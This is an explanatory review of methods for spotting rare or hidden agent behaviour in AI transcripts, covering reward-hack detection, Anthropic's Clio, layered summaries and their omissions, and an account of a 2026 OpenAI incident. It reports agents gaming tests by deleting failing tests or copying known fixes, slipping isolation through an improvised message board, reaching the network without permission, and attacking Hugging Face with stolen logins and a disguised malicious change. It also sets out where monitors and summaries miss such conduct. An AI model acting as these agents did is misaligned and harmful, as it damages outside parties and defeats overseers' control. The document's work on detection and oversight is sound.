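Both tools failed on a model trained to assume that the user was a woman. They reported that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the training, but they missed the assumption itself. A later check found that the assumption rarely showed in the answers, so there was little for either tool to find. Kempf and colleagues knew about this miss only because somebody had planted the trait, since their measures cover only the differences a tool reports.

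Agent transcripts are much longer than chat answers. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu et al., 2026) automates a social science method for analysing them. The system labels what happens in each transcript, groups the labels into broader categories and stops at "saturation", when more reading adds nothing new. Across six collections, it recovered 73–91% of the failure types that people had listed, and found others. Stopping at saturation is risky if rare behaviour matters, because a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from 100 transcripts in a row.

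Comparison also helps reader models that know what they are looking for. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether models could detect reward hacking in 517 coding transcripts, about half of which contained some. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it read each transcript alone and 63% when it read several together. (The scores are a version of F1, not the share of hacks found.) Hacks were easier to spot when a larger share of the runs in the set were honest. However, Claude wrote these transcripts on request, and exploits that agents find themselves may look different.

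*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes a method that creates its own groups. It calculates a "fingerprint" for each answer from the model's gradients, which show how training on that answer would change the model, and sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. An expert who doesn't know the loophole then decides which cluster looks suspicious. The method doesn't need a second set of runs, but it requires access to the model's internals. The clustering returns two groups even if none of the answers exploits a loophole, so the expert must be able to judge that neither is suspicious.

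Some misconduct is visible only across several transcripts. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) gives the example of someone who asks for a file-encrypting script in one conversation and a ransom note in another. The paper's tool, Meerkat, clusters the transcripts and then has an agent search the clusters. The review is supervised because a user must first state what counts as a violation, though the statement can be quite general.

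Meerkat searched 364 transcripts from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work by typing commands. It found that the entry's developers had given the agent correct answers in a file of instructions. When the team replaced the runs that mentioned this file with runs from the next-best entry using the same model, the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and the entry dropped from first place to 14th. Comparing models on the benchmark might have misled a reviewer, because the developers had cheated rather than the model.

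### Turning a find into a rule

Once somebody has found an exploit, supervised methods can search for it with little effort. Zhong and colleagues spent less than ten minutes choosing six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench, which they added to a judge's instructions. Those instructions already included a request to look for cheating and a rule that changing tests was never acceptable. The researchers then measured how often the judge rated a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one, and how many cheating runs it caught when it was allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the honest ones.

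| Judge | Correct ranking, without examples | Correct ranking, with examples | Cheating caught, without examples | Cheating caught, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 68.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9% | 71.2% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90.5% | 90.7% | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with extended reasoning | 96.7% | 92.6% | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges a little but lowered the strongest judge's detection rate by 28 percentage points. The team thinks the examples may have led it to focus on particular patterns instead of reasoning more broadly. That would resemble how the radiologists searching for nodules missed a breast mass. However, the team tried only one set of examples, and another set might do less harm. Replacing GPT-4.1 with a newer model helped far more than giving it examples. For a strong judge, it may be safer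 to leave the general instructions unchanged and search for known exploits in a separate pass.

That separate pass doesn't always need a language model. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system from the security company Rival. Once a team understands a fault, it writes a check for it, often just a database query or a text pattern. The check runs on later transcripts and raises an alarm if the fault returns. The system also sorts the steps of agents' runs into clusters, and its simplest mode assigns every new step to the nearest existing cluster. A new exploit would then be placed in an old cluster, and Dar warns that outdated categories can distort the view of new data.

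The most reliable response is to close the loophole. Before each run, Epoch AI deletes all project history later than the original bug report and blocks network access, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains. The makers of SWE-bench have also removed the later history from their own copies. NIST, the US standards institute, wants evaluators to standardize such practices because cheating has already begun to cause them problems.

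But agents find other routes. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that after the company cleaned up the local copies, agents next looked for the project and its solution on the code-sharing site GitHub. Blocking the site was harder than the company expected.

Cursor measured how common each route was. Jain had a model read 731 runs by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and decide whether the agent had looked up the answer, without telling it which runs had passed. The agent had taken the fix from the project's history in 9% of the runs and found it on the public web in 57%. A rule based on the Commit0 finding would have caught the first kind but missed the second, which was about six times as common.

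## Summaries of summaries: what Anthropic's Clio and layered summaries keep and lose

Reviewers who use Docent or Hodoscope can open the original record whenever they doubt a summary, but analysts who use Anthropic's Clio cannot. Anthropic wanted to study how people use Claude without letting its analysts read users' private conversations, so Claude reads the conversations and the analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes the system as a way to discover uses and risks that nobody had thought to look for.

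### From a conversation to a category

Clio starts by extracting *facets*, which are answers to a fixed set of questions about each conversation. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of messages, but a language model has to infer others, such as the task the user wanted done. The model describes the task in about a sentence, leaving out private information. Clio turns these descriptions into embeddings and groups them with *k-means*. This method starts with k provisional centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. There can be thousands of groups.

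Claude then reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description. It also sorts the clusters into a hierarchy of broader categories, so an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that 100,000 conversations cost about $49 to process.

Each level of summary loses detail. In WildChat, a public collection of chats, one person asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Another asked for things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". At the lowest level, Clio put the first request under technical guidance on language models and the second under deep philosophical questions. At the top level, it put both under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", an accurate label that gives almost no information about either request.

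### What the accuracy test measured

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats that Claude wrote in 15 languages on 20 broad subjects. Clio summarized and clustered the chats without being given the subjects, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats under the right subject, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. On a second set, about harmful or unethical topics, it got 84% right.

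These are good results for broad subjects, which averaged nearly a thousand chats each, but they are weak evidence about rare behaviour. If five of the chats had shared an unusual strategy and Clio had misplaced all five, its accuracy would have fallen by less than 0.03 percentage points.

People also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The most common fault was leaving out some of the user's requests when a long conversation covered several topics. In these cases the summary usually kept the more harmful requests, which suits a safety team but makes new, harmless strategies easier to miss.

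Clio's best-known find was a large cluster of requests for search engine keywords, all on one topic and from many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so someone reading them one at a time would have had little reason to flag any of them. When staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated network using Claude to produce spam and removed the network.

The team also used Clio to check Anthropic's automatic safety filters. They compared how often the filters flagged the conversations in each cluster with how worrying Claude rated them. The filters wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

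### Too rare to report

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. This protects privacy, because a description of a very small group could identify its members, but it also removes the rarest behaviour. For example, if the minimum were 20 conversations (a made-up figure), a strategy that appears in one of every 100,000 conversations would occur about ten times in a sample of a million, too few to keep a cluster of its own.

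Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without the minimums, and a few authorised people can open the conversations behind a suspicious cluster. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour such as a single case of extreme misuse. One reason is that k-means puts every conversation in a cluster, however badly it fits. If 5 conversations in a cluster of 1,000 show a strange strategy, and Claude names the cluster after reading 50 of the summaries, it has a 23% chance of seeing any of the five. Even if it saw one, it would probably leave the strategy out of the title, because its instructions are to describe what the conversations have in common.

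Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that it became the basis of the company's index of AI use in the economy. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, write their own questions for about 250,000 conversations each. METR's conversations were Claude Code sessions.

The outside groups received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic warns that badly worded questions can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the published accuracy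 figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic, not about how Claude behaved. The company also plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially, which will hide more of the rare behaviour from outside researchers.

The system can still report how often a very rare behaviour occurs if somebody has defined it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, which would be about five in its sample of 250,000.

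### Harm that shows only in aggregate

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer's desktop. A request to click a button on a website might come from a developer testing the site or from a *click farm*, which cheats advertisers by faking clicks. A filter that checks each request separately can't distinguish the two, but a person who saw a thousand such requests from one user probably could.

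*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two layers of summaries. In the first layer, a language model reads one interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and include screenshots. It reduces this to a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single request, so in the second layer the model reads them together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the types of use and the possible harms. It also rates how serious the harm is, and this rating determines which reports people see.

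The report cites representative interactions. If a reviewer agrees that it looks worrying, they read those and a random sample of the user's other interactions. The random sample is a good precaution because a model that has misjudged a user will probably cite the interactions that fit its mistake.

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared first-layer summaries with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. Both figures include summaries with minor faults. A summary could also leave out a clever but harmless trick and still pass.

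The second layer is harder to check. Sumers and colleagues call its reports highly reliable but give no figures. Their reviewers opened the original interactions only when a report looked worrying, so they could catch false alarms but would seldom find harm that a report had left out.

The system did flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not described. The team had given the model a list of harms but also told it to flag anything else that was clearly harmful. In 2025 they were extending the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so that specialists could review how people used Claude in those areas.

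### Omission, invention and softened wording

An *omission* occurs when a summary contains only true statements but leaves out a relevant fact from the record. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that keeps failing one of its 20 tests. The agent deletes that test, and the other 19 pass. A summary of this work could go wrong in several ways.

| Summary | Fault |
|---|---|
| "The agent changed the program, and all 19 tests passed." | Omission: the sentence is true, but the deletion is missing. |
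| "The agent deleted a test with the user's permission." | Invention: the user never gave permission. |
| "The agent tidied up the test files." | Softened wording: the deletion is there, but it sounds harmless. |

A reviewer can catch an invented permission by looking for it in the transcript. Softened wording still points to the right event, but gives the reviewer little reason to look it up. In a 2026 case at OpenAI, for example, a summary played down a deceptive act. When a summary omits an event, the reviewer has nothing to look up. Coding agents that summarize their own history to save space have the same problem. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), which studies these agents, notes that an agent has little reason to search for something if it doesn't know that the summary removed it.

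### How losses multiply

If each layer of summaries keeps a detail with probability q, and the layers act independently, the detail survives n layers with probability qⁿ.

| Chance of surviving one layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 97% | 94% | 91% |

A system that keeps 90% of rare details at each layer loses more than a quarter of them in three layers. In practice the layers aren't independent. If the first summarizer keeps a detail because it looks important, the next will often keep it for the same reason. But higher layers describe what many records have in common, so they may be much more likely to drop something that appears only once.

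Layered summaries are more likely to keep a behaviour that is repeated. If ten interactions contain the same trick and each first-layer summary has a 0.7 probability of mentioning it, at least one summary will almost certainly mention it and, on average, seven will. The second-layer summary can then include the pattern. Layered summaries are therefore much better for detecting click farms than for detecting a single strange run.

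Measurements on AI agents' memory suggest that 70% per layer is a realistic figure. When an agent's history gets too long, its software replaces the older part with a summary, and later summarizes that summary along with what has happened since. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) tested three rounds of this, each cutting the text to about a sixth of its length. After the third round, 31.5% of the facts about particular events were left, equivalent to keeping 68% per round.

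*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) spread twelve facts through a long document that an agent read in pieces. An agent that relied on repeated summaries recalled 33% to 56% of the facts at the end, and it did worst when it summarized most often. *LANTERN* (2026) tested 1,894 facts from 94 conversations and found that 63% were still recoverable after a model had summarized roughly the first half of each conversation.

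These agents used the summaries to continue a task, not to look for new behaviour, so the percentages won't transfer exactly. But two of the causes apply to any summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that a summarizer has to select what to keep before anyone has asked a question, and that each later summary can only discard more. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules are lost first. The exceptions are often the most valuable part for someone looking for a new strategy.

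### Lost qualifications

A summary can keep a finding and drop the conditions that limit it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned results about specific people into general claims, the past tense into the present, or descriptions into recommendations. One study had found that two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option".

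DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries written by human experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

Some of these changes are harmless. For example, the measure counts a switch from "did not result in" to "does not increase" as a broader claim, though many readers would see little difference. The models are also old now. But in a summary of agent runs, a similar change could turn "the agent asked for permission in the three runs that we checked" into "the agent asks for permission".

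Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries of 100 medical abstracts drew broad conclusions in 40 cases, compared with 20 in the abstracts themselves. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but the evidence is weaker than their recommendation suggests.

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a *temperature* of 0 than at 0.7, where temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's wording is.

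### Working from the record to the summary

Doctors have studied omissions closely because a missing fact can harm a patient. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 inventions in 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts. In another review, of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, 47% of the summaries had omissions and 42% had inventions.

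Lin and colleagues look for omissions by finding important sentences in the record that the summary doesn't cover. They used 5,000 hospital admissions to train a model that predicts which sentences doctors would include in their own summaries. For a new patient, a language model checks the 100 sentences with the highest predictions against the AI-written summary, and the system lists any that are missing.

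Two doctors reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries without knowing which method had produced them. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions. When a general language model judged importance instead, the average was 3.3. Both averages would have been lower if both doctors had to agree, but many of these summaries evidently lacked several facts that a doctor would have wanted.

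The method would be harder to use on agent transcripts, because few people have written summaries of them for a model to learn from. It also learns what people have usually considered important, so it might give a low score to a strategy that nobody has seen before.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, avoid judging importance by testing for one chosen fact at a time. They change that fact in the source, for example from "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds", and leave the summary alone. They then calculate

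Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

where ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model gives to each token of the summary S, X is the original source and X′ is the changed one. If the summary includes the fact, it should become less probable after the change, so Δ should be large. If the summary omits the fact, Δ should be close to zero.

They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained the fact and the other didn't. Given one random summary of each kind, the method correctly identified the one with the omission 76–83% of the time, depending on the language model. The best method that only compared the texts was right 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also affects Δ. When they corrected for this in a simpler version of the method, its score fell from 71–78% to 59–62%. The method also needs somebody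 to name the fact, so it can't be used for behaviour that nobody knows about.

### Which remedies help

Asking for surprises in a separate question seems worthwhile, because the model then doesn't have to fit odd details into its summary of the main events. The explosives case shows that an open-ended instruction can work, though we can't estimate a success rate from one example. Reviewers should let the model answer "nothing notable", because Anthropic found that when Claude is asked for a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however small. Claude can then exaggerate further when it titles the clusters, for example by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". A separate question also can't help if the model doesn't recognize the behaviour as odd, as with the copied fixes in the version history.

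Fixed fields make a summarizer address points it might otherwise skip. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces the instructions used by the agent software OpenClaw, which require exact section headings and tell the model to record who said what. A field such as "tests changed or deleted" would have prevented the omission in the example above. Fields work best for checkable facts, and ordinary code can fill in some of them. They are risky for matters of interpretation. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, Claude has to fill in a field for the user's attitude to running, and might conclude that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes it. Fields can also cover only what their designer thought of.

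Links to the source help a lot when people know what they're looking for. In the test with twelve facts, an agent that could look things up in the original recalled about 95% of them, but the researchers asked it for each fact. A reviewer who has never heard of a strategy won't look it up, so reviewers also need to do some random reading, as in Anthropic's computer-use reviews.

Comparing independent summaries can reveal omissions even if nobody knows beforehand what is missing. A second summary can include details that the first omits, and a reviewer can look where the two differ. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many details both omit. Suppose one summary lists 20 notable details and the other lists 18, with 12 in common. The second summary includes 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If it includes 60% of all the notable details, there are 30 in total. The two summaries list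 26 between them, so about four are missing from both.

This estimate is too low if both summarizers miss the same things, which is likely when they are the same model with the same instructions. In a related test, Karkehabadi and colleagues had one model judge eight times whether a summary omitted something. The share of "yes" answers identified the faulty summary only 55% of the time. Using different models or instructions would probably give more independent results, but none of these studies tested that on transcripts.

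A manager can measure the loss directly by adding known details to some transcripts, running the whole system, and counting how many remain after each layer. Suppose that 34 of 40 planted details survive the first layer, 22 the second and 15 the third. The second layer loses the largest share, so it is the one to fix first. Overall, 38% of the details survive, although with only 40 planted details the true rate could be between about 23% and 54%.

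The result depends on what the manager plants. Clio's summaries tended to keep harmful requests and drop harmless ones, so a planted threat would probably survive more often than an unusual but innocent-looking command. The manager should therefore include details that look routine, and plant some details in only one transcript. A detail planted in fifty transcripts would test whether the system can find a click farm, but it could survive every layer even if the system loses nearly everything that happens only once.

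## The message board at OpenAI: seen early, recognized late, reconstructed with AI readers

In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand agents at OpenAI were doing the same forbidden thing. Staff saw signs of it several times over eight weeks, but the company understood how serious it was only after the agents had broken into another company's computers. This happened even though behaviour that recurs in many transcripts should be easier to notice than behaviour that appears only once.

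The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but in July 2026 about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised on an internal server, and about 700 joined an attack on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the attackers mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

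### Who saw what, and when

In its own technical report of August 2026, OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Runs continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
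| 5 July | After an outage, responders found signs of a takeover of the server that hosted the board | They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and set up a new one |
| 7 July | – | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and stopped the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Login details in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face |

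The repair in early July produced a new server without the old messages, but it did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the first board, and by the afternoon of 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had built another. OpenAI says that, at the time of the repair, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board or what the messages between agents meant.

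The discovery on 19 July was indirect. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. The alert that started the investigation came from separate actions by agents against OpenAI's own systems. Without those actions, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that the attackers were its own agents.

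This timeline rests on OpenAI's word. Wijk and colleagues did not check it, because confirming the company's report was outside their brief.

### Signs nobody collected and signs nobody passed on

Some signs went unseen because nobody was looking. The agents' reasoning in the transcripts was often blunt. One agent that discovered the board wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI already had models that read agents' reasoning and raised alarms, but it had used them mainly on internal coding agents and much less on research runs.

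A modest random sample of transcripts might have been enough to catch the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents that week. If there were 50,000 (a made-up figure), the 1,200 on the board made up 2.4% of them, and 100 random transcripts would have had a 91% chance of including at least one of theirs. Catching the board early would have been harder. Six hours after the first message on the main board, 76 agents had posted, or 0.15% of 50,000, so 100 transcripts would have had only a 14% chance of including one of theirs.

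Choosing transcripts by task would have improved the odds. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. Anyone searching for cheating could reasonably start with long runs on tasks no model has solved.

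The behaviour had also been growing during training, although nobody was counting it. When OpenAI reviewed past runs, it found that agents in one training run behind the research model had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly flat while the rate of more serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply, so anyone tracking only the total would have missed the increase.

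The failure after the sightings of 26 May and 27 June was of a different kind. OpenAI had the information, so more monitoring would only have produced another alert like the ones staff had received.

These decisions probably look worse in hindsight than they did at the time. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool and constantly deals with cheating in training, so a few agents leaving notes for each other may have looked like one more oddity. That excuse is reasonable for May but weaker for 27 June, when responders knew that agents were using the board to move around the internal network.

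The evidence was also split between groups. One team had seen the messages in May, and the responders in July saw a damaged server. OpenAI says that such behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents, which would explain why nobody was responsible for combining the evidence. The volunteers who found Kepler's strange star had a discussion board for observations that fitted none of the expected answers, but OpenAI's staff apparently had no equivalent that incident leaders read.

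### OpenAI's account, its critics and the new rules

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. But it admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is blunter and describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Trends in OpenAI's own training data support Axios' account. The exact combination may have been rare, but at least two of the factors had been building up for weeks.

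Marcus (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, and wants the management replaced. The article quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives before the incident about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the company added no protections.

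If the employees are right, executives knew they might be missing signs and accepted the risk. But this does not explain why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, when the monitoring worked.

OpenAI's changes address both problems. Reader models now check the reasoning and actions of frontier models in training and evaluation as well as in coding. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI is also building tools to end evaluations when nobody answers a page, and writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run. Unauthorized coordination between agents is one of the triggers. (The incident also prompted Anthropic to review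 its own past runs.)

The pause rule may matter more than the extra monitoring. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false before letting the run continue. The rule works only if staff classify the alert as serious, and the responders in June evidently didn't think it was.

OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about the board. But OpenAI now knows what happened, and a monitor that catches a known incident may still miss the next one. Several methods in the LHC Olympics also did better once the teams knew the answer.

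The claim also leaves out false alarms. If a monitor wrongly paged somebody for 1% of 50,000 runs, staff would get 500 false pages, which would take 250 hours to clear at 30 minutes each. After clearing the first few hundred, staff would probably be quick to dismiss the next.

Escalation also depends on staff being willing to speak up. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the incident investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the outside investigators. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with those investigators. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to the incident or the outside investigation.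 In a joint letter, the three deny any foul play and say the company's messages about the dismissals have made current staff afraid to speak.

These statements don't show who is right. But if OpenAI's employees believe the letter, some may keep the next odd observation to themselves, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

### How three people reviewed 1,300 transcripts

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study how the agents had behaved. The outsiders were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 worth of AI models, which OpenAI supplied free. They took no payment.

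OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation covered only seven questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The company could remove confidential material from the published report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the team paraphrased others. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They admit they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in when choosing some of their wording, but they stand by the findings.

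They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several times longer than a million tokens. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute, without stopping to look anything up. Even if every transcript had been only a million tokens long, the whole collection would have taken one person about 34 years of full-time reading.

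The team therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. On the last visit, OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, a rate at which one pass over 1.3 billion tokens takes just over three minutes. A typical search, which they called a sweep, had three steps:

1. A reader model went through every transcript in chunks, looking for one kind of behaviour. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
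2. Another reader model studied the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It looked up some of the surrounding transcripts and wrote a report.
3. The investigators read the reports and checked selected passages themselves.

They ran twelve sweeps over the full collection, each looking for something they had described in advance, such as agents helping each other at no benefit to themselves, or trying to warn a human. They also asked a reader model to search a collection for anything interesting. Many of its claims were wrong, but it also found real conflicts between agents that nobody had asked it to look for. An open-ended search like this is worthwhile if somebody has time to discard the wrong claims.

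The machine-written reports came to well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, one person would need about 35 hours to read a thousand pages once. Reader models had cut decades of reading to about a week's worth, but that was still too much for three people who also had to interview staff, check passages and write. The investigators say they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis for three of the twelve sweeps.

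The review was expensive, at about $300 per transcript, but the price covered many passes and much further analysis. Checking a random sample once for unauthorized communication would cost far less.

### Tracing messages to test what was missing

For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for keywords linked to known steps of the attack. Such a search can miss agents that mattered in other ways, and the team couldn't tell from the transcripts how many were missing.

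The message board was a separate record of the same events, and the investigators had a nearly complete copy. They picked 100 messages at random and had a reader model search the collection for the agent that wrote each one. If the collection had included every agent on the board, it should have contained the author of every message.

Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reader model found the authors of only three. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and found the authors of six of the same 15. The difference matters, because a message can go untraced either when its author is missing or when the search is poor. If c is the share of messages whose authors are in the collection, and r is the chance of finding an author who is there, then the expected share of traced messages is

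c × r

The first search traced 20%, but it missed at least three of the six authors who were there, so its r was at most a half. Assuming the matches are correct, coverage is therefore at least as high as the traced share.

Fifteen messages are also too few for a good estimate. Six out of 15 is 40%, but the true figure could be from about 16% to 68%. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some failed searches, the first collection probably covered about 30% of the activity.

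For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler and broader rule. It searched the ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the address of the message board, whatever the agent had used the board for. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. In a new test with 100 random messages, a reader model traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them, and six more to an agent but not to a particular action. It found no author for the last one. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, apparently because one message fits two categories.)

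Most of the six came from parts of a run missing from the transcript, either because it ended too early or because a restart had wiped some of the activity. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their agents produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain slightly over 90% of it. With one failure in 100, the agents' true share could be as low as about 95%, so this sample doesn't quite support their first figure, though it is still a large improvement on 30%.

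Better coverage corrected some basic misunderstandings. Messages on the board kept mentioning "PHASEONE", which the team had taken for a stage in a large project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. Most of these concerned ways to cheat the scoring, and the agent wasn't one of the main organisers of the attack, so a collection selected by steps of the attack was a poor source of information about what it did.

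The test starts from messages on one board, so it would miss a run that used only other channels. Agents did use other channels, including outside services, but the team's scans suggest that these carried a small minority of the messages.

Other reviewers can use the same test whenever agents leave traces outside their transcripts. For example, they could take 100 random changes from a database's log and look for the run that made each one. If they find the run for only 60, either the collection is missing runs or the search is failing to find runs that are in it. Examining the other 40 should show which.

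### What the reader models got wrong

While preparing a chart, a reader model overlooked a large part of the data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reader model reported several made-up differences between two collections of transcripts. Made-up differences are especially hard to catch because investigators can't check whether one collection has more of something by reading a single passage.

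The errors of judgement may be more troubling. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The reader model's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The team had a second reader model check the case, and its review suggested that the first account had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

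Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One likely cause is that a transcript is full of the agent's reasons and hardly mentions the people the agent harms. A reader model might do better if it had to write down what the agent did, to whom, and which human had allowed it before seeing any of the reasoning. The investigators got somewhat better results by changing their instructions, but they don't report testing this approach.

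Here a second opinion made the account worse. An investigator who checked only whether the two readers agreed that the case was minor would have been reassured.

The reports also often failed to highlight the most important findings. An investigator with a thousand pages to read relies on the headings and the first few paragraphs, so they may miss a discovery on page 40 of a report.

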